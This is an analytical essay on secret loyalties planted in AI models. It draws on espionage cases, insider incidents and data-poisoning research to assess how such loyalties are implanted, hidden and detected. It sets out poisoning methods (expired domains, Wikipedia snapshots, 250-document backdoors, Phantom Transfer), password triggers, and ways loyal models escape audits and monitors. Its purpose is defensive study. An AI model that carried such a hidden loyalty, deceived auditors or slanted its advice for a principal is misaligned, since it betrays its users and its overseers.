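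Whoever made the change didn't need poisoned data or any knowledge of machine learning, and it affected replies across X at once. But it was so clumsy that users noticed within hours. A line telling a purchasing assistant to "consider long-term supplier relationships" would have attracted less attention. A model can push a political claim without serving a principal, and nobody outside xAI can say whether the change was meant to benefit anyone without knowing who made it and why. Restoring the old prompt was enough to undo the change because the weights were still the same.

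Pliny the Liberator gave DeepSeek's R1 its backdoor through text in public code repositories, which is closer to what an outside implanter would have to do. Banerjee and Aarne stress that one person did this alone, and reasonably expect a state could do more.

However, the effect of Pliny's text was fairly easy to achieve. It encouraged a model to drop its safeguards, which many kinds of prompt can do, and it did not have to teach the model whom to favour or when to keep quiet. We also can't infer much from one success about how often such attempts work, because nobody has counted the malicious texts that developers filtered out or that had no effect on models. Anyone repeating the demonstration should switch off web search, since a model that can look up the repository while answering doesn't need to have learned anything from it.

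In the clearest insider case of 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October on a charge of trying to intercept conversations with a hidden recorder. The engineer had worked there since July 2025, and staff found the device behind a television in an executive conference room about two days after it was installed, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, noted that the complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights or source code.

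These are allegations, and they concern listening rather than tampering. They matter for the employee row because they suggest that someone inside a leading AI company was willing to risk prison to act against it. The case was also easier to investigate because it involved a physical device, and cameras had filmed the engineer near the room. Investigators would have no comparable evidence for 300 doctored tenders in a folder of 6,000.

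So far, suppliers have featured mostly in warnings and demonstrations. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a poisoned dataset or a poisoned copy of a model can turn a coding agent against its user, for example by making it run an attacker's code. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) includes the makers and handlers of hardware, because a single compromised component could let an attacker change a model's weights. Neither reports a loyalty planted in a real product, but companies routinely buy data, models and hardware from suppliers they don't know.

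### Three conditions for a catastrophe

Favouring one supplier wastes money and may harm patients, but most writing on secret loyalties is about something far worse, such as a coup. Banerjee argues that harm on that scale requires three conditions at once: the loyalty must take hold as intended, it must stay concealed, and the model must be both able and in a position to help its principal.

Training can fail to produce the intended loyalty in two ways. The model may not understand the principal's goal, though Banerjee thinks models already can or soon will be able to. Or it may understand the goal but learn a different one. Banerjee imagines someone training a model to nudge conversations about Korea towards the views of Kim Jong Un. The model might instead learn to favor authoritarian governments in general, and users would soon notice.

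The narrow loyalties that researchers have planted, including Lamerton and Roger's, have mostly behaved as intended, but nobody has shown the same for a model that serves its principal across every kind of work. A loyalty must also survive any later training, so an implanter would prefer to plant it at the end. But developers keep updating their models after release, so even a loyalty planted then may face more training. As of late 2026, this first condition holds for narrow loyalties in the laboratory and remains an open question for broad ones.

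Banerjee is least sure about a model's ability to hide a planted loyalty. Unlike a human spy, who can plan silently and meet contacts in private, a model often writes out its reasoning where a monitor can read it, and its operator can deny it any private channel. Reading a model's reasoning is becoming less effective as a safeguard, because newer models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps.

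Whether a loyalty stays hidden also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for it. In 2025 Tom Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that undetected loyalties were not yet a risk, because someone who tried a million different inputs would probably notice a hidden agenda. Lamerton and Roger's results a year later weaken that argument, because their narrow loyalties escaped audits that relied on the models' answers. The models acted on the loyalty only in a rare kind of conversation, so it could stay hidden without the models having to outwit anyone.

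Banerjee names three abilities that might each be enough to meet the third condition: doing AI research without human help, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling physical systems such as robots. Banerjee calls the second speculative and expects the third to take longer. The first matters most because it would let a model pass its loyalty on to its successors.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote in their report that current models lack the "situational awareness, intelligence, and agency" to scheme for an attacker. As of December 2026, that claim is too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already found models getting better at telling tests from real use, which is a large part of situational awareness. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. At the leading companies, models write most of the code and do more and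 more of the research, though they have not replaced the researchers. Models now largely have the separate abilities, but nobody has demonstrated one that combines them to serve a principal for months without slipping up.

Banerjee expects a calculating attacker to wait until models can do AI research themselves. Planting a loyalty earlier carries the same risk of discovery for less gain, and the attacker might have to do it again for the next model. Attackers may still prepare while they wait. Banerjee expects several states to have people inside the leading companies by then, so a developer that starts vetting its staff only once its models can run the research may be too late.

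None of this applies to Ostrand. A commercial principal has no reason to wait, because the assistant can already read a tender and write a persuasive paragraph, and the hospitals already use it where they make their decisions.

### How likely is it?

In August 2025, Davidson told Filan that the gravest outcome, an AI-enabled coup in the United States, had a 10% chance of happening, but called the figure "very made up". The reasoning is more useful than the number. Davidson thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will build superhuman AI, that little will constrain their chief executives, and that some of them will use AI to increase their own influence. Davidson said an early sign was that Elon Musk was altering Grok's prompts to promote political views he liked.

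Davidson estimated a 40% chance for each of two further steps. A leader would have to do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, and the plan would have to work. It could fail if military reviewers found the loyalty before it spread to their equipment, or if the AI turned out to have a goal of its own. Multiplying the two chances gives 16%, and doubts about the earlier steps bring the result closer to 10%. Davidson then noticed that a company leader and a head of government could each attempt a coup, so perhaps the two risks should be combined. If each were 10% and they were independent, the total would be 19%.

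In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson put the chance of a coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, compared with around 2% if existing political trends continued without AI. The 10% includes coups in which AI systems openly obey a president, so the share that involves secret loyalties must be smaller. Neither figure covers lesser harms, such as corrupt purchasing, so a hospital can't use them to decide how carefully to check its assistant.

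A sceptic can point out that nobody has publicly identified a planted loyalty in a deployed frontier model, despite years of research on backdoors and many people eager to find the first one. The usual reply, that a successful loyalty would stay hidden, is true whether or not any exist, so it isn't evidence that they do.

How much comfort to take from a clean record depends on how good the search was. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a model has a planted loyalty, and d the chance that the search would find one if it were there. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a model has a loyalty after a search that found nothing is

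p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose 50 models in 1,000 are loyal to someone, so p is 5%. If a search catches 90% of them, 5 remain among the 955 models that pass, or about 0.5%. If it catches only 10%, 45 remain among 995, or about 4.5%, which is only slightly below the original 5%.

The sceptic's argument is therefore strong for crude, always-on bias. Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators can find a consistent political slant by asking a model about politics many times, so d is high. For a narrow loyalty that appears in one unusual kind of conversation, d may be close to the 10% in the example, and a clean record is weak evidence that the loyalty is absent. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a warning about executives, but its diesel cars also show how behaviour can escape testing. Their software recognised an emissions test and cut emissions for its duration, so the cars passed official tests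 for years before outside researchers measured them on the road.

The record is also weak evidence about the future. If skilled attackers are waiting until a loyalty is worth the risk, there would be little to find in 2026 even if the danger were large. Davidson did not think hidden loyalties were a risk at the time, but he told 80,000 Hours that they were technically more plausible than a model developing and hiding a goal by accident, because somebody would be working hard to make them succeed. His comparison covers only technical difficulty. A planted loyalty also requires someone with the access and the nerve to plant it. The number of such people depends on companies and governments, and it can't be measured by testing models.

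## What the search for human moles teaches

Intelligence services have long searched their own staff for hidden loyalties, and official inquiries have described their failures in detail. Three espionage terms fit planted models quite well. A mole works inside one organisation while secretly serving another, much as an assistant might look for ways to help Ostrand in every conversation. A sleeper agent behaves normally until a signal comes, like a model that is honest until it sees a password. A double agent appears to work for one service while another controls them. A model would be a double agent if its developer had found and removed a planted loyalty but let the implanter believe it was still there.

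### Three moles and how they lasted

Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for 23 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. The FBI arrested him almost nine years later, in February 1994. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), his betrayal led to the execution of ten Soviet sources.

Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. In 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that he was worried about being approached in Rome, his next post, and the examiner passed him. In 1991 he reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners, but a different examiner tested him again four days later and passed him. The CIA had just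 finished a background check in which colleagues described his lavish spending and one said it would be no surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy. The first examiner that year did not have the results, and the security officer who reviewed them saw no sign of espionage.

Ames's finances eventually exposed him. In 1989 a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means. He earned less than $70,000 a year but had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The only investigator on the case looked into the report, then left for a two-month training course and pursued other leads afterward. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had known about the lost operations and chose 29 to examine first. The following year the team found that many of Ames's bank deposits coincided with his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. The committee noted that this evidence had been available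 since 1986. It made 23 recommendations, including that the CIA examine everyone with access as soon as it discovered a loss, inform the FBI immediately, restrict what suspects could see, and rely less on the polygraph.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, almost exposed Ames by arresting so many of the agents he had betrayed at once. It then fed the CIA false explanations, including that the agents and their American handlers had been careless. A commercial principal could face the same problem. If Ostrand suddenly won nearly every close tender, the hospitals would look for a reason, and Ostrand might offer an innocent one, such as a new discount.

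Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialised in Soviet counterintelligence, lasted much longer. He spied in three periods between November 1979 and February 2001, with years of inactivity in between. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that in 25 years the FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked for a detailed account of his finances. The FBI reinvestigated his background once and did not follow up the warning signs. Hanssen often searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but nobody checked the records unless someone had already made an allegation.

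The FBI spent years looking for this mole in the wrong agency. It became convinced that an innocent CIA officer was responsible and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on him. It did not receive information that identified Hanssen until late 2000. It offered him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and arrested him after he left a package for the Russians. The Inspector General made 21 recommendations, including a permanent unit to look for moles inside the FBI, a central file for doubts about employees, financial disclosure, random polygraphs, and computer audits to catch employees checking whether they were under suspicion. Four years later, the FBI had still not carried out some of them, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

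Ames and Hanssen began spying after they were hired, but Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She was like a model that has a hidden loyalty before its buyer first tests it. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) dates her recruitment to late 1984 and her arrest to September 2001, more than 16 years later. She passed the agency's hiring process and a 1991 security reinvestigation, and received an award from the deputy head of US intelligence. According to a press headline collected in *Ana Belen Montes Espionage Case*, she also passed at least one polygraph. She had reportedly trained in Cuba to beat the test.

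A colleague reported a suspicion about Montes in 1996, but she admitted nothing when a security officer interviewed her. Four years later, the officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and told the bureau about Montes. The Inspector General praised the investigation that followed and recommended a joint review of how agencies share such information. The Inspector General also recommended keeping polygraph charts for at least 35 years. When FBI examiners reread Ames's 1986 charts in 1993, they saw signs of deception that the CIA had missed. An AI developer could likewise keep complete records of its audits so that later reviewers can look for signs the first ones missed.

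In all three cases, evidence from outside the routine tests exposed the mole. Such tests may still be useful, because inquiries like these examine spies who escaped for years and leave out those whom a polygraph caught early. But the cases show that a determined person can pass, and that passing can do harm. The CIA's investigators took Ames's 1991 polygraph result as a reason to suspect him less, and they put their inquiry into him on hold that autumn.

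### The arithmetic of rare traitors

When traitors are rare, even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumes a test more accurate than the evidence suggests a polygraph would be. Examiners can set the test to catch most spies or to accuse few innocent people.

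| Setting | People who fail | Spies among them | Innocent people among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Accuse few innocent people | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first setting, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. To see why, let π be the share of spies in the workforce, s the chance that a spy fails and f the chance that an innocent person fails. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is

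πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Here 0.1% of the people tested are spies (π), and 80% of spies (s) and about 16% of innocent people (f) fail the test. A spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent person, but there are 999 innocent people for every spy, so nearly everyone who fails is innocent. At the stricter setting, about one in 20 people who fail is a spy, but most spies pass.

The same calculation applies to a company that screens thousands of fine-tuned models for planted loyalties, and to an auditor who tests a single model for loyalty to many people. Banerjee's wider list of possible principals has up to 2,000 names. If a test wrongly reports a loyalty 1% of the time, testing an honest model against all 2,000 names would produce about 20 false alarms, each casting suspicion on an innocent person.

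The council recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors often use imperfect tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with. The council found no such test to follow the polygraph. An auditor of an AI model has more ways to follow up on a first alarm, such as swapping the names on the bids, comparing the model with an earlier version and looking through its training data.

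Several mediocre tests can also be better than one strict test if their errors differ. Suppose the company in the council's example accused only people who failed three separate tests, each set to catch 80% of spies and wrongly flag 16% of innocent people. If the errors were independent, about five of the ten spies and 41 innocent people would fail all three. The single strict test wrongly flags about as many innocent people but catches fewer than half as many spies. The errors would not be independent if someone could pass all three tests by staying calm. An auditor who asks a model about its loyalties in three different wordings has much the same problem, because a model trained to deny a loyalty would probably deny it each time.

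False alarms do less harm when the suspect is a model than when it is a person. Investigating an honest model may take a developer a week, but a false accusation can end an innocent employee's career. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the agency, and some officers lost their jobs without adequate justification. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the reaction against Angleton weakened the CIA's search for spies for years. A developer can therefore make its tests of models quite sensitive, as long as it doesn't treat each alarm as an accusation against the people who trained the model.

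Even a poor test can deter people. Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known he would have to take a polygraph the following year, though he went on to pass it. An audit could likewise deter someone from planting a hidden goal in a model if they overestimate what the audit can detect. It is less likely to deter someone inside the company who can run the audit privately and see what it misses.

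### Where the comparison helps the defender

An investigator can test a model far more often than a person. Ames remembered his polygraphs, and passing the first one made him less anxious about the next. A model can be restarted from the same saved copy for each test, with no memory of earlier questions unless someone has added them to its training data. Repetition also makes small biases visible. If an honest assistant chooses Ostrand in 30% of close tenders, the result in a sample of 100 will usually fall between 21% and 39%. In a sample of 10,000, it will usually fall between 29% and 31%, so a tilt of two percentage points would stand out. But testing more tenders does not help if the loyalty appears only in conversations about repairs.

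An auditor with access to a model's weights can also record everything the model computes while it answers, though the recorded numbers are hard to interpret. A polygraph, by contrast, measures the body's reactions, and the National Research Council pointed out that an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved can react in much the same way as a liar.

Ames and Hanssen also relied on the kind of private channels that an operator can deny a model. Ames met his handlers in Bogotá and Vienna, and Hanssen left documents at hiding places around Washington. But a trigger could still reach the hospitals' assistant inside an ordinary tender, and closing private channels also removes a source of evidence. Much of the evidence against Ames and Hanssen came from their contact with their handlers, including chalk marks on a mailbox, notes in the rubbish and packages of cash. A model that carries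 its instructions in its weights may never need to contact anyone, so investigators may have no such contact to detect.

### Where it helps the implanter

A human mole is one person, but a loyalty planted in a model can be in every copy of it. If all the hospitals use the same assistant, they may all get the same slanted advice. Most of Ames's colleagues were loyal, and one of them reported him, but asking one copy of the assistant to check another will tell the hospitals little, because both copies have the same weights and may hide the same loyalty. They would learn more by comparing the assistant's advice with that of a model from another supplier.

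Financial checks also won't expose the assistant, because it has no bank account, expensive house or unexplained trips abroad. They could expose the contractor who planted the loyalty, so they still make sense for people with access to training. Most buyers cannot run such checks, but they can use the method that exposed Ames, whose investigators compared records of his deposits and his meetings. The hospitals could compare Ostrand's wins with the dates on which the supplier updated the assistant. If Ostrand's share of close tenders jumped from 30% to 45% just after one update, they would know which update to ask about.

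An implanter can also rehearse known audits with a model, whereas the KGB gave Ames no training for his polygraph and just told him to relax. Being able to copy and retest models easily therefore helps both implanters and auditors, and implanters can do it first. Hanssen's searches for his own name suggest that a company whose models work on its internal systems should keep its audit plans where those models can't read them, and should check whether any model tries to find them.

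### Posing as the principal

A spy who takes orders has to know who is giving them. In a false-flag approach, an investigator exploits this by pretending to represent the spy's foreign employer. The FBI used one against Earl Pitts, another of its own agents who had spied for Moscow. FBI officers posed as Russians, and Pitts dealt with them for more than a year before his arrest in 1996. The deception worked partly because Pitts's original Russian contact was cooperating with the FBI and made the introduction.

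Hanssen's attempts to resume spying show how much depends on such proof of identity. In 1993 he approached an officer of Russia's military intelligence service in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia". The officer refused his package, and the Russians protested, apparently believing that the US government had sent him. In 1999 he wrote to the KGB's successor under the same alias and suggested a hiding place that he and the KGB had used before. The following month the agency paid him $50,000. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, he had always refused to tell his handlers his real name, so the alias and the old hiding place served to identify him.

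With a loyal model, the roles are reversed, because the agent has to recognise its principal to know whose orders to favour. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes several ways it could do this. The implanter could teach it a password. The model could also ask for information that only the principal should know, or recognise the principal from their writing style and other details that are hard to fake.

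Each of these gives an investigator something to imitate. The simplest approach is to write to the model as each suspected principal in turn, make a request it ought to refuse, and see whether it complies more often for one of them. The messages need to look realistic, because a competent implanter will have trained the model to refuse crude imitations. An investigator who can alter the model can also train a copy on invented documents that make it believe it is in contact with its principal, or edit its written reasoning as it works.

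The hospitals could try a modest version themselves by sending the assistant a message from a supposed Ostrand sales manager, asking it to leave a late delivery out of its report, and then sending the same message in a rival's name. If possible, they should repeat both with the version from before fine-tuning. An honest model may also obey someone who sounds important, so obedience to a chief executive or a president is weak evidence of a secret loyalty on its own. The investigator needs to find a difference in the model's responses that the person's apparent authority does not explain.

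Refusal is also weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. If the model responds only to a long random password, it will treat an investigator without the password as it would anyone else. The FBI had Pitts's old contact to vouch for its officers, but someone investigating a model may have no help from whoever implanted the loyalty and no idea what the password looks like. However, a principal who relies on a password has to get it to the model every time, which leaves evidence in the logs.

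So far, only argument supports using this method on models. The essay reports no experiments, and the success with Pitts shows only that the method can work on a person. The method also assumes that the model takes orders, but a loyal model need not take any. A message from the politician would not have triggered Lamerton and Roger's model, which responded to users with extreme views. Ostrand's assistant may not need orders either, since it can see Ostrand's name on a bid.

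Researchers could test the method by planting several loyalties, each requiring the model to recognise its principal in a different way, then giving auditors a list of suspected principals but no passwords. They should also include some honest models, without telling the auditors which ones, to count false alarms as well as successes.

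## Screening the training data

Most ways of planting a hidden loyalty involve the training data, which a developer can examine before a model learns from it. Screening involves recording where each item came from, filtering out what looks bad, having another model rate how concerning samples are, and keeping a copy of everything in case a problem appears later. The hospitals never see this data, so they can't screen it themselves, but they can ask their supplier whether anyone did.

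### Recording where the data came from

Banerjee and Aarne recommend saving the web address and collection time of every page of pre-training text and noting which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. The developer should also log every later change to the data and store the originals where nobody can overwrite them. Data from outside suppliers, such as the old tenders, needs closer scrutiny, but Banerjee and Aarne think researchers still have to work out how a supplier could credibly vouch for it.

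A tender can have a complete history and still be doctored. Such records can reveal a substitution, where someone changes the data after it has been checked and before a model trains on it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply this could be done. Publishers of large image datasets often released only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images afresh. Some of the addresses were on domains whose owners had stopped paying for them. For about $60 a year, anyone could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets, each with more than 400 million images. An attack can work with far fewer. By replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of one dataset, the researchers could make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60%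 of the time.

Wikipedia had a different weakness, because developers train on snapshots that copy its articles in a predictable order. An attacker could vandalise an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the bad text even if an editor removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any such edits, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles this way. They also looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset, and found none.

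Both weaknesses have partial remedies. A publisher can list a hash of each image so that users can discard any file that no longer matches, and six of the datasets in the study adopted this. But websites also resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images, most of them harmless. Holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day would give editors time to undo about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% in five minutes. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that some developers still publish training data as web addresses they don't control, so the problem remains.

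### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

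The documents planted a crude backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as a success because the text was noticeably garbled at that point. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 raised the score by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

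In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. A developer therefore can't count on making a poisoned batch safe by adding clean data.

Such small numbers defeat spot checks. If K of N documents are poisoned, a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them with probability

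1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ.

If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of one million has only about a 22% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 12 million. A person reading one document a minute would need roughly a hundred working years to read them all, and would still have to recognise the poisoned ones. Fine-tuning sets are much easier to sample. If 300 of the hospitals' 6,000 tenders are doctored, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But a reviewer may still miss it, because each doctored tender ends in a recommendation that looks defensible.

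The figure of 250 comes from a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, a very simple behaviour that does not advance any principal's interests. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether this backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more harmful backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text of three models. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the malicious command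 at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest (600 million) did so on 13.1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

So clean post-training doesn't reliably remove poison, and larger models may be more vulnerable. But poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, that many documents made the agent issue the command on about 10% of prompts on average. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the same kind of trigger, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. A backdoor that does something useful for an attacker and survives post-training may need far more than 250 documents.

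### What ordinary filters remove

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect because it is repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Their filters also remove some poisoned text, although they weren't designed to find it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much poisoned text would get through if someone posted it in comments across the web. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted test comments into saved copies of pages.

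About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the later filters let through 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. The chance that a given page would carry a planted comment into the training data was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. That may sound negligible, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set. Advertisements, by contrast, were useless to an attacker because their text never appeared in what the crawler saved.

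At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try to poison about 190,000, which is feasible with automated commenting. The real number is probably higher, because many sites require a login or have moderators, and because the test comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can be as effective as 250 long documents.

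A filter built to find poison would make the attacker's job even harder. If it caught 99% of the comments that now get through, the attacker would need to try about 19 million pages. Banerjee and Aarne are more pessimistic. They calculate that, for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker could beat even a filter that catches 99.9% of poison with 287 million poisoned tokens, only 0.00029% of the data. Hu and colleagues likewise say that filters would need to catch nearly everything. Both groups are right that a filter can't guarantee clean data, but one that forces an outsider to publish a thousand times as much text is still worth having, because a campaign that large is harder to hide. A filter does much less against an insider who knows how it works.

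Filters also reject clean documents by mistake. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of a billion clean documents loses 10 million of them, which gives developers a reason to set it leniently. A filter can also stop working without anyone noticing, perhaps because someone has tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest checking for this by planting samples known to be bad and seeing whether the filter catches them.

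The study by Graf and colleagues is also the closest to what Ostrand might try. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to rate statements favouring that company as more likely. Clean instruction tuning, a form of post-training, then removed much of this effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while one roughly ten times its size kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite with their malicious command, which survived better in larger models. The reason for the difference is unclear, and all these models were tiny by commercial standards.

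Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting destroyed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Text that plants a loyalty could survive in the same way, since a sentence praising Ostrand's scanners means the same thing after a competent rewrite.

### Having a model rate the samples

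A language model can read far more training documents than people can. Lamerton and Roger tested this kind of screening on the data they had used to make a model loyal to a politician. They mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 at random from each mix, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, to rate each one for concern from 1 to 5. The table shows how many conversations received a 5 and how many of those were poisoned. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of conversations rated 5 that would be poisoned in a much larger sample.

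| Poisoned share of the mix | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Rated 5 | Poisoned among those | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36% to 92% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23% to 88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6% to 79% |

The apparent decline from 71% to 33% could be due to chance, because the intervals overlap so much. One more poisoned conversation among the last three would have doubled the 33%. The counts suggest that the monitor did better than guessing, because poisoned conversations were much more common among its top ratings than in the mixes as a whole. But it probably gave a 5 to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations in each sample.

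Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That works if there are few false alarms. In each sample, two ordinary conversations, or about 2%, also received a 5. At that rate, a billion documents would produce 20 million false alarms, far too many to investigate. The hospitals' 6,000 tenders would produce about 120, which an experienced buyer could check in a few days. Having a model rate every item is therefore most practical for fine-tuning sets.

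The test was also easy, because the poisoned conversations included an assistant encouraging people to commit political violence. Any monitor would be unlikely to give a 5 to a recommendation that dwells on a rival's warranty. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data might escape monitoring entirely.

### Poison that looks harmless

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced data of this subtler kind. They instructed one model to favour a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while it gave short answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer in which their filters found a reference to the subject. The remaining answers looked innocent, such as a temperature conversion or a sentence rewritten in the passive voice. Other models fine-tuned on them still often named the subject when asked for their favourite leader or country. The method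 builds on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data, but it also works between models from different companies.

None of the 11 defences the researchers tried stopped the attack consistently. Even a model told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples. With those samples removed, GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining data named Reagan in 64% of its answers, compared with 80% when the researchers removed samples at random. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the figure only to 60%. Models trained on clean answers almost never named him. The filters did work on a standard attack that used an odd trigger word, where they caught every poisoned sample.

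Training examples that each look harmless can also teach a model bad behaviour through what they have in common. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes an experiment in which a model adopted Hitler's persona after training on individually innocent facts about him. The paper also describes what it calls inductive backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data because the model infers both from the pattern of the examples. A filter that checks examples one at a time may therefore flag none of them.

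Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, but Draganov and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. They tried their filters on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. A model told what to look for caught every poisoned sample in both. A simpler filter based on unusual word counts caught all the samples about Hitler but none of those about Israeli dishes. Developers rarely know what to look for, so these results show what a filter could do if they did.

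The strength of Phantom Transfer depends on the share of samples that are poisoned, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by limiting how much of a fine-tuning set comes from any one supplier or model, but only if it has kept records of both. Draganov and colleagues poisoned every sample in most of their experiments, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern that the filters missed.

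### Would a strategic loyalty be easier to spot?

A model could be trained to name the United Kingdom as its favourite country, or to look for chances to help the British government and hide what it is doing. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that the data needed for the second behaviour would probably be more plentiful and more conspicuous. It would have to identify the principal and present the principal's interests favourably. For a catastrophic loyalty, it might also have to show the model how to recognise an opportunity, when to stay hidden and how to pass the loyalty on to later models. A filter could look for discussions of these topics, which are rare in ordinary training data.

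Kwon is fairly confident that planting a loyalty takes more data than planting a fixed trigger, but less confident that each sample would look suspicious. The evidence so far also supports the first claim better than the second. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to plant their narrow loyalty, far more than a fixed trigger needed, though some of those conversations only taught the model when not to act. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that an outsider could plant a sophisticated loyalty through web text.

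Phantom Transfer and inductive backdoors weaken the other half of the argument, because they show that a model can learn something the individual samples don't reveal. They don't settle the matter, because the models learned a favourite country and a borrowed persona, neither of which requires planning on anyone's behalf. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues still considered it an open question whether anything more complicated than a memorised string could be planted as durably through pre-training data. Researchers could test this by using data that has passed a strict filter to try to plant a loyalty that requires planning, then measuring how the model behaves in situations the data never covered.

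For now, filtering looks more promising against a model that plots a coup than against one that slightly favours a supplier, because a slight preference is much closer to what Phantom Transfer has already planted.

### Keeping the data for later

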